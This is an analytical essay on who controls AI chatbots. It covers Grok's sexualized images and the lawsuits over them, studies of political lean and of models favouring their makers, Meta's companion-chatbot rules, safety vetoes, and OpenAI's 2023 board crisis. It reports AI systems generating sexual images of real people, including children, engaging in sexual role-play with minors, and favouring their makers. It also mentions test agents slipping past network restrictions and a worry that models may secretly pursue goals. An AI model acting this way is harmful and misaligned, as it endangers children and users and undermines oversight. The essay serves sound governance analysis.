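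xAI first responded to press questions with the phrase "legacy media lies". X's safety team then warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. Salvaggio objects that this treats Grok as a neutral tool. The company had chosen the training data, the filters and automatic publication, and Grok's published prompt stated that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage. Grok also already labelled some images as unsafe for work, so the company could have used the same detection to block them.

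Musk joined in at first. According to the Techdirt writers Masnick and Bode, he had Grok put his head on an image of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". After reports that users were making such images of children, he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over such material.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Arizona's attorney general also opened one (Arizona Attorney General’s Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*).

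On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws over sexualized images made with Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies left out industry-standard safeguards to win users, and that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that X misled the public in January about new limits on editing pictures of real people, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Its evidence includes the prompt that xAI published for Grok, which tells the model to "assume good intent".

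The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material is abhorrent and has no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

New Mexico went further on 1 December by suing Musk personally as well as xAI, X and SpaceX. Its complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children living in the state and that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Willis's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026) reports that this case too rests on state consumer protection law. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

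These images resulted from the company's product decisions. It launched the tools to everyone and, when the abuse became public, restricted them instead of withdrawing them, so an employee acting alone is not a plausible explanation. Inference about Musk's views doesn't explain the images either. It is still unclear how far Musk made the product decisions himself. His posts show that he knew about the trend and enjoyed part of it, but not that he ordered weak safeguards or rejected stronger ones. New Mexico has named him as a defendant, so its case may produce evidence about his role.

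### Measurements of Grok's politics

In 2025, The New York Times tested how far xAI's prompt edits had shifted Grok's political answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and submitted them through Grok's API, the interface for software developers. Each time, they added a system prompt that xAI had previously used. They ran the questions many times and collected thousands of answers.

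By the 11 July version, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the July version named the left. Answers moved sharply left just after the antisemitic posts and back again days later, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

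The design isolates the effect of the prompt well. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions also gave more neutral answers to the same questions. But the reporters could only test the prompts they had, and xAI had not published all of them. The test shows that the company's edits shifted the politics of Grok's answers, and Musk's public complaints link those edits to him. A third of the answers shifted the other way, which suggests that an owner who wants a more conservative chatbot can't reliably get one by editing its prompt.

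Grok still leaned right in October 2026, at least when researchers forced it to choose. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

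Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from its web searches. It found a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The researchers also noticed extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that users could not see. These instructions raise doubts about whether its published prompts are complete, but they do not show that the extra text caused the lean.

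OpenAI objected that the test used its API rather than ChatGPT, which it said it designs to be objective by default. According to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), the consumer versions of both chatbots refused to recommend candidates, but Parikh later got round the refusals with simple prompts and saw broadly similar results. GPT's political lean was at least as strong as Grok's, so a lean alone is weak evidence that an owner ordered it.

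Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, allows a more specific test of whether Grok serves Musk's interests. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia, using a text classifier to estimate how strongly the writer of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the writer seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia exaggerated differences in both directions, perhaps because the model wrote about each politician as their supporters would.

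Koch and Posztos then checked whether it favoured candidates whom Musk had helped. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political fund, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had not. The biographies of the first group leaned only 0.016 further right on the authors' scale, well within the margin of error. With so few candidates, the comparison could have missed a modest bias, but it rules out an extra shift more than half as large as the shift other Republicans received.

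### Do models favour the companies that made them?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are lenient towards the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 versions of the request. They registered their method before running the experiment. Other AI models then scored how favourable the answers were.

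A simple average would mislead, since some models are kinder about everything and some scandals are worse than others. The authors therefore modelled each score as

*Y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ν* + *θχ* + error,

where *μ* is the overall average and the next four terms allow for the model answering, the news story, the model judging and the wording of the request. The last factor, *χ*, is +½ when the story concerns the model's own maker and −½ otherwise. The partiality *θ* is therefore the extra favour a company's models show towards it, on a scale from −1 to 1. To see whether chance could explain the result, the authors shuffled the data a million times and recalculated it.

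| Company | Partiality (*θ*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's models were about four times as partial as OpenAI's. In one answer, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's views and dismissed the matter as a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. Even so, four companies' models showed some partiality, and only one of those companies belongs to Musk.

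Finke and Casper can't tell why the models are partial. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might do so by accident, for instance by training them on text written by its own employees. A model might also become partial without anyone directly causing it. At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial, which may be real improvement or may mean they recognised that they were being tested.

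Other results are less consistent. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI, found that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. That test covered political opinions rather than news about xAI, and used an older model, so both findings could be correct. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a narrower measure. Models read a post tagged with a company's name, then estimated the chance that systems like themselves would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two GPT models gave OpenAI no advantage, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google's. Whether a model favours its maker evidently depends on the model and on what researchers ask.

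### Meta's rules for companion chatbots

Meta's models showed no measurable loyalty to Meta. The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg instead concerns how far the company's chatbots could go in romantic or sexual conversations with children. Meta offers AI characters on its social networks that people can talk to as companions. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. People familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen restrictions to make the chatbots more engaging. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived and denied that he had resisted safeguards.

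The rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said the passages about children were mistaken and contrary to its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. Whether Zuckerberg approved those passages has not been established. Reuters also reported that he had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbots, and Meta did not comment on that.

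More evidence came from New Mexico's lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children on its platforms. Reuters reported on internal documents from the case that became public in January 2026. The state alleges that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots although safety staff had warned about sexual conversations. In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's. According to notes from a meeting the previous month, he wanted less restrictive rules than those proposed.

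Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. It pointed out that the same papers show Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to sexually explicit chatbots, and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18. The documents suggest that he set some limits himself and rejected others that his staff wanted. The most damaging passages are colleagues' accounts of what he decided, which are weaker evidence than an instruction in his own words.

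They are still more direct evidence of an owner's part in setting a chatbot's rules than anything public about the Grok edits of February or May 2025. Meta's staff raised their objections through the normal process, and according to the employee, Zuckerberg's decision ended the argument. The public learned of it almost two years later, through a court case. The same month, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

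## What makes a safety check a veto

A safety veto is the power of a person or body to stop a training run, a release or a change in a model's behaviour. Meta's staff could object to the rules for companion chatbots, but they had no safety veto. Even a veto may fail, because someone else may have an override, the power to set the veto aside or remove the people who hold it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for control over AI. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act when they should have.

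The paper distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, restrict or stop an AI system, while institutional control depends on whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. At Harrow, an engineer who can restore an old system prompt with one command has technical control, but she may have no right to use it. A committee with the right to block a new prompt can't exercise that right if nobody tells it about the edit and it can't lock the file.

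Most of the paper's support comes from analogies with refereeing, banking, aviation and other fields, which the authors call "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their standard is useful for describing a check, but meeting it doesn't show that a check will prevent harm.

### Powers that resemble a veto

Advice can change a decision only by persuading or embarrassing the decision-maker. Before Sweden's parliament votes on a bill, senior judges publish an opinion on whether it is legally sound, but parliament can pass it anyway. A head of safety who writes a critical memo is in a similar position, except that the memo usually stays private.

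The power to delay a decision is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Tsebelis does not count the upper houses of the British and Austrian parliaments, because the lower house can eventually overrule them. An enforced delay may still be useful at an AI company, since it gives directors time to meet and staff time to object. A request for delay doesn't guarantee that time, because the chief executive can decline it.

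A required sign-off is a veto if a refusal is final and nobody else can sign instead. It has a practical advantage over a right to object, because the change can't go ahead until the signer approves it. If the signer is asleep, the change waits until morning, whereas someone with only a right to object has to find out about the change in time to object.

Some rules trigger a stop automatically, so nobody needs the courage to refuse when the time comes. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, and an AI company can promise not to release a model that passes a set threshold of dangerous capability. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, such rules only move the judgement to whoever defines, measures and verifies the trigger. If the owner can decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold, the rule doesn't bind the owner.

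The power to dismiss a decision-maker also differs from a veto. Tsebelis ignores a president's power to dismiss the government when he counts veto players, because it does not block a law. Similarly, a board that dismisses a chief executive does not reverse her last order, and her successor could keep it in place. The threat of dismissal may still deter her from giving the order.

### Six tests

Six questions help to show whether a check on an owner amounts to a veto:

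1. Can the body stop the action?
2. Does it act before the action?
3. Does it receive information by right?
4. Can the person it checks remove or overrule its members?
5. Can that person rewrite its powers?
6. Has anyone used or tested the power?

We can answer the first question only for a particular action. Germany's upper house must agree to laws that concern federalism but not to most others, so Tsebelis counts it as a veto player only on some issues. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may halt a release, but we can't infer from that alone whether it can block a new system prompt.

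A check's timing matters most when nobody can undo the action. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies. It can easily restore an old prompt, but that doesn't help people who have already acted on a bad answer.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why a safety body needs a right to information. The shuttle broke up during its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after insulating foam had damaged a wing at launch. While it was in orbit, engineers assessing the damage asked for images, and shuttle managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers therefore had to prove the shuttle was in danger without images that might have shown it.

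Access alone may not be enough, since someone must have the time and skill to interpret the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside evaluators working inside a company may likewise see a great deal but be unable to stop anything.

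The Columbia investigation is also relevant to the fourth and fifth questions. The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said compromised the independence of its checks before each flight. A rule also offers little protection if the people it restricts can keep granting exceptions. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Some waivers were unavoidable because NASA could not redesign or replace the part, but more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

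The journalist Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers and would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

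The investigators drew partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, whose managers can't relax a requirement without approval from separate technical and verification bodies. They also examined the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready for launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The gap suggests that independent checking helps, but it may also reflect other differences between the rockets and their customers.

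NASA's remedy is harder to apply to an owner. NASA headquarters outranks the shuttle's managers and can protect a safety authority from them. At a company like Harrow, Ms Vale in effect fills the role of headquarters, so an authority funded from the top would depend on the person it was meant to restrain. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask of any AI supervisor "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They propose paying supervisors from a fund that all participating companies pay into, and having them report to someone the company cannot dismiss.

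A veto can still matter when someone can override it. Legislatures can usually overrule a president's veto, but only if enough members agree, and this often forces a compromise. A safety committee would likewise keep considerable power if Ms Vale needed two thirds of an independent board to overrule it, but its decisions would only be advice if she could overrule it alone.

The six tests also can't show whether a body is willing to refuse. In Tsebelis's theory, veto players restrain policy less when they want similar things. Ms Vale could give permanent seats on a committee to people who share her opinions. The committee might pass the first five tests and still never stop anything she wanted, so it also matters who chose its members.

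### Why a count of stops is ambiguous

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that someone has used a stop or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that neither has happened. Otherwise they regard the authority as "a claim, not a fact". However, they do not think more stops mean better control.

Suppose Harrow's release committee has reviewed 40 models and approved them all. Every model may have been safe, or the committee may be timid or may never have seen the doubtful ones. Staff may also have fixed the problems beforehand because they expected a refusal. Tsebelis describes this happening in France after the left won power in 1981. Legislators worried that the Constitutional Council would strike down their laws, so they copied wording from its earlier decisions into new bills. Counting only the laws it struck down would have understated its influence.

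If the committee had instead refused ten of the 40, that might have meant that it was vigilant or that Harrow's developers were careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, which is more informative. But staff could inflate that count by putting an obvious flaw in each proposal for the committee to remove. The committee's written reasons would be harder to fake and would show what kind of problem it had caught.

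A body that uses its smaller powers may still not use its strongest one. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A drill can provide some of the missing evidence. An outside observer could have an engineer submit a prompt that breaks the company's rules, without warning the reviewers, and record whether the reviewers catch it and whether the software then blocks it. This would test the procedure and the technical lock, but not whether the same reviewers would refuse a change that the owner badly wanted.

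### A board for models used inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose a board with the power to decide whether a company's own staff may use a new model. They argue that companies will use their most advanced models internally first, perhaps for a long time, to write code and do research. A committee that examines only public releases would miss this use. They worry that such a model might secretly pursue goals of its own, or that a small group might use it to gain power without outsiders noticing.

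Under their proposal, a team of technical and governance staff would test the model, apply restrictions and report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board could ask for more tests or consult outside experts. It would then decide whether to allow the model's use and, if so, by whom and for what. The team would give people access only after the board approved. Later, the board could review usage daily, audit permissions and request new evaluations, especially for models that the company kept updating. Monitoring software could automatically lock out users who broke the rules.

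This board would do well on the first three tests because it could stop the model's use, would decide beforehand, and would be entitled to information under the company's rules. Its independence is less certain. The authors prefer outside experts to employees, but the company would appoint them and write the document that defined their authority. For models that raise national security concerns, the authors suggest that government officials could serve instead. They acknowledge in a footnote that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's former board as evidence, but they don't say who could disband or overrule the board they propose. The sixth test can't be applied because the board is only a proposal and has no record to assess.

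### An overnight order at Harrow

Suppose Ms Vale is Harrow's chief executive and holds most of the votes. At 11pm she decides that the company's chatbot is too cautious about medicine. She tells the engineer on duty to delete a sentence from the system prompt that stops the chatbot from recommending doses of prescription drugs, and the new prompt is live by 11.20pm. The chatbot has half a million conversations an hour, and one in 200 includes a question about a dose. By 7.20 the next morning, it has had 20,000 of these conversations without the safeguard.

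Harrow's head of safety advises Ms Vale but cannot give orders to the engineer. If someone calls the head of safety in time, she can explain that the chatbot often gets doses wrong. Ms Vale may well listen, and such advice probably stops many bad ideas. If Ms Vale doesn't listen, or if nobody makes the call, the edit goes ahead.

The release committee has more formal power, since Harrow can't release a new model unless its five members approve. They approved the current model in March, partly because it did well on medical questions in tests. But it was tested with the sentence that Ms Vale has now deleted. Deleting the sentence doesn't count as releasing a new model, so the committee's rules don't require her to ask again. The committee could have blocked the model in March, but people are now using a version of the chatbot that it didn't review.

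The directors learn of the change two days later from a newspaper, after the chatbot has had about 120,000 conversations about doses under the new prompt. The directors can tell Ms Vale to restore the sentence, or dismiss her and appoint someone who will. But she can use her votes to replace them, and they will have that in mind when they decide whether to confront her.

Now suppose that a trust like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Harrow's seven directors, and that Ms Vale can't remove the trustees. The trust has no authority over the prompt. To undo the edit, it might have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act against Ms Vale, which could take weeks. But the trust does make the board's threat to dismiss her more credible, because directors who vote to do so can keep their seats. If Ms Vale expects this, she may not give the order.

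The table applies the first five tests to her edit. An invented company has no history, so the sixth does not apply.

| | Head of safety | Release committee | Board without a trust | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the edit? | No | No, only new models | Yes, by ordering a reversal | Only through the board |
| Does it act beforehand? | Only if someone calls | No | No | No |
| Does it get information by right? | No | About new models | Yes, but it may not know to ask | Only what the charter grants |
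| Can Ms Vale remove or overrule its members? | Yes | Yes, they are employees | Yes | No |
| Can she rewrite its powers? | Yes | Yes | Largely, through her votes | Not alone |

### Extending a release check to later changes

Harrow could require the committee's approval for any later change that materially affects safety. But someone would have to decide which changes are material, and at 11pm that person might be the engineer or Ms Vale herself. Requiring approval for every edit would remove that decision, but if the prompt changed daily, as Grok's once did, a committee of senior staff could hardly examine each edit as carefully as it examines a new model.

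Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that could stop large training runs, the release of highly capable models and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. None of these powers would cover Ms Vale's edit. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a register of the standing instructions that people give to AI agents, recording a named owner, a purpose and an expiry date for each. If Harrow did the same for system prompts, Ms Vale's name would be on the change and it would lapse unless somebody renewed it, but it would still take effect that night.

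Stix and colleagues count certain prompts as part of an AI system, so their board would have grounds to treat a new prompt as a new system that needs approval. But their procedure has one approval before staff start using a system, followed by continuing oversight. The procedure also covers only use inside the company, so it would not apply to Harrow's public chatbot.

A veto blocks changes to whatever is already in place, so after release it can protect the wrong version. Once Ms Vale's prompt is live, a committee with only a veto cannot restore the old one, and it may slow the repair if every edit needs its approval. The committee therefore also needs the power to order a reversal.

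One workable arrangement would be to protect only the passages that the committee relied on when it approved the model. The software would reject any edit to those passages unless a committee member entered a second key. Ms Vale's engineer couldn't then delete the sentence about doses at 11.05 without that key. Other edits would go through and appear in a log, and any committee member could restore the previous prompt immediately.

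Ms Vale could replace the member who refused to use the key or order engineers to remove the lock. Either would take time and involve more people, some of whom might object. But if everyone with a key works for her, the lock only delays her. To make it a veto, Harrow would have to give the second key to someone she can't dismiss and prevent her staff from bypassing the lock.

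## A board that can dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worked under a board he had no legal power to replace. Four of its directors dismissed him on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday he had his job back and three of the four were leaving. Much of what the public knows about those days comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, filed the lawsuit in 2024.

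### Why the board looked strong

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees all signed agreements that put the mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

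*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how the board's control worked. The nonprofit owned a small company that acted as general partner of the investors' partnership, so it ran the partnership while the investors only supplied money. The small company also managed the operating business underneath, in which Microsoft had a 49% stake. The board therefore controlled every part of OpenAI, although the nonprofit owned no more than half of the operating business. That business warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers a related company, likewise ranks the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

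The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, not to the investors, and no shareholders could vote them out. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Formally, they were in a much stronger position than the directors of Meta or SpaceX, who need the votes of the chief executive they supervise to keep their seats.

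But three directors had left the board in 2023 and OpenAI had not replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, the company's president and board chairman Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors with no shares in OpenAI. These were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Removing Altman took four votes, and he and Brockman were unlikely to agree, so Sutskever and all three independent directors had to vote for it.

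### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote them up at the other directors' request. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he sent the 52-page memo only to the independent directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026) reports that the directors relied partly on this memo when they voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

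The board told Altman of its decision on a video call at about noon on Friday and announced it shortly afterwards. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he had known nothing in advance, although his company was OpenAI's largest investor (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

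On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Murati planned to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. OpenAI also discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal, but the talks ended without an agreement. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement".

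On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and it was prepared to take any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. That day employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman agreed that he and Brockman would not get their board seats back, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff, included in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*,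 Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

### Why the directors dismissed him

The directors gave one reason for dismissing Altman (OpenAI, 2023). They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made their job harder, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. According to the summary, the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons, and the board had acted within its discretion. But the summary also found that the board had acted hastily,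 without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

The review is the most thorough investigation of the dismissal, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI kept the full findings private. Some of what OpenAI published was still favourable to the old board. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor saying the directors had "acted in good faith".

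The directors' own accounts fit the review's finding on trust better than its finding on safety. Toner wrote on X soon after the events that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow the company's work. In recorded sworn testimony shown to jurors in 2026, she said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*.

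Toner's main examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without that body's approval, and that she learned of this only later. In November 2023 OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. Toner said the body's procedures had become "less slapdash", but she still considered it fragile when she testified.

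Murati gave a similar account. She testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the Deployment Safety Board's review, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Toner had reason to defend Altman's dismissal because she had voted for it. That reason for doubt applies less to Murati, who had supported his return.

McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, also had doubts about Altman's candour. One of her examples was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men had disclosed their interest and stayed out of the vote.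 Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and used to work for him.

Personal motives may also have played a part. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October. The same month, Toner published a paper discussing criticism of OpenAI's safety protections, and Altman raised it with her because US regulators were investigating the company. Nadella testified that he had heard hints of "jealousies" but never a clear explanation.

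These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them whether anyone had checked if GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. None of them is on record as saying that it was. WilmerHale could reasonably call that a breakdown in trust, but the information in dispute was partly about safety. Sutskever's charge about the safe development of AGI also makes it harder to treat safety as irrelevant.

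### The trial and its outcome

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped found by turning it into a business that enriched its insiders. He wanted as much as $150 billion paid to the nonprofit and an end to the for-profit structure. According to Ruwitch (2026), he also wanted both men removed from their posts. A complete victory would therefore have removed Altman by court order, after the directors' own attempt had failed.

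Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk still had to prove the facts that Schizer was asked to assume. Schizer estimated that the lawyers had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by then.

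The jury never decided whether those facts were true, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with any wrongdoing. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge dismissed the case the same day, including the claim against Microsoft (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

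### Why the legal power did not hold

The directors gave way because the company seemed about to fall apart, not because anyone overruled them in court or outvoted them. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because of the risk of collapse and called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

The employees had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Aprill and colleagues argue that the employees' letter might have meant more if the signatories had not had an interest in "cashing in".

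The letter is also poor evidence of what the staff thought of the dismissal. An employee with $1 million in shares might have signed even if she privately agreed with the board. If the letter worked, Altman would return and her shares would probably keep their value. If it failed and most of her colleagues left, the shares would lose much of their value whether she had signed or not, and she would want the job at Microsoft. Signing made sense in both cases. She had a financial reason to refuse only if she expected most people to stay and the company to do well without Altman. Murati, too, supported Altman's return despite serious complaints about him, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of collapse.

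Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Almost 750 people would normally struggle to find jobs together, but Microsoft could employ them all and already supplied the computers they used. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work without OpenAI. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified. He said he was trying to reassure customers and keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI.

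It is less clear how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella "instrumental" in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board, and jurors saw texts between Nadella and Altman about possible directors. Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But whatever Nadella intended, the job offer helped Altman because it made it much easier for staff to leave.

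The directors also told their potential allies very little. They had a 52-page memo but published only one general complaint, and staff who wanted to know what Altman had done wrong could not find out from the board. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Finally, dismissal was the only strong measure that didn't depend on Altman's cooperation. The board could legally have ordered every new model to go through the Deployment Safety Board, or demanded regular safety reports. But Altman would have carried out the order and supplied the reports, and the directors did not trust him to do so honestly. McCauley said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. A director with independent access to the test results could have objected to a single release without putting the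 whole company at risk.

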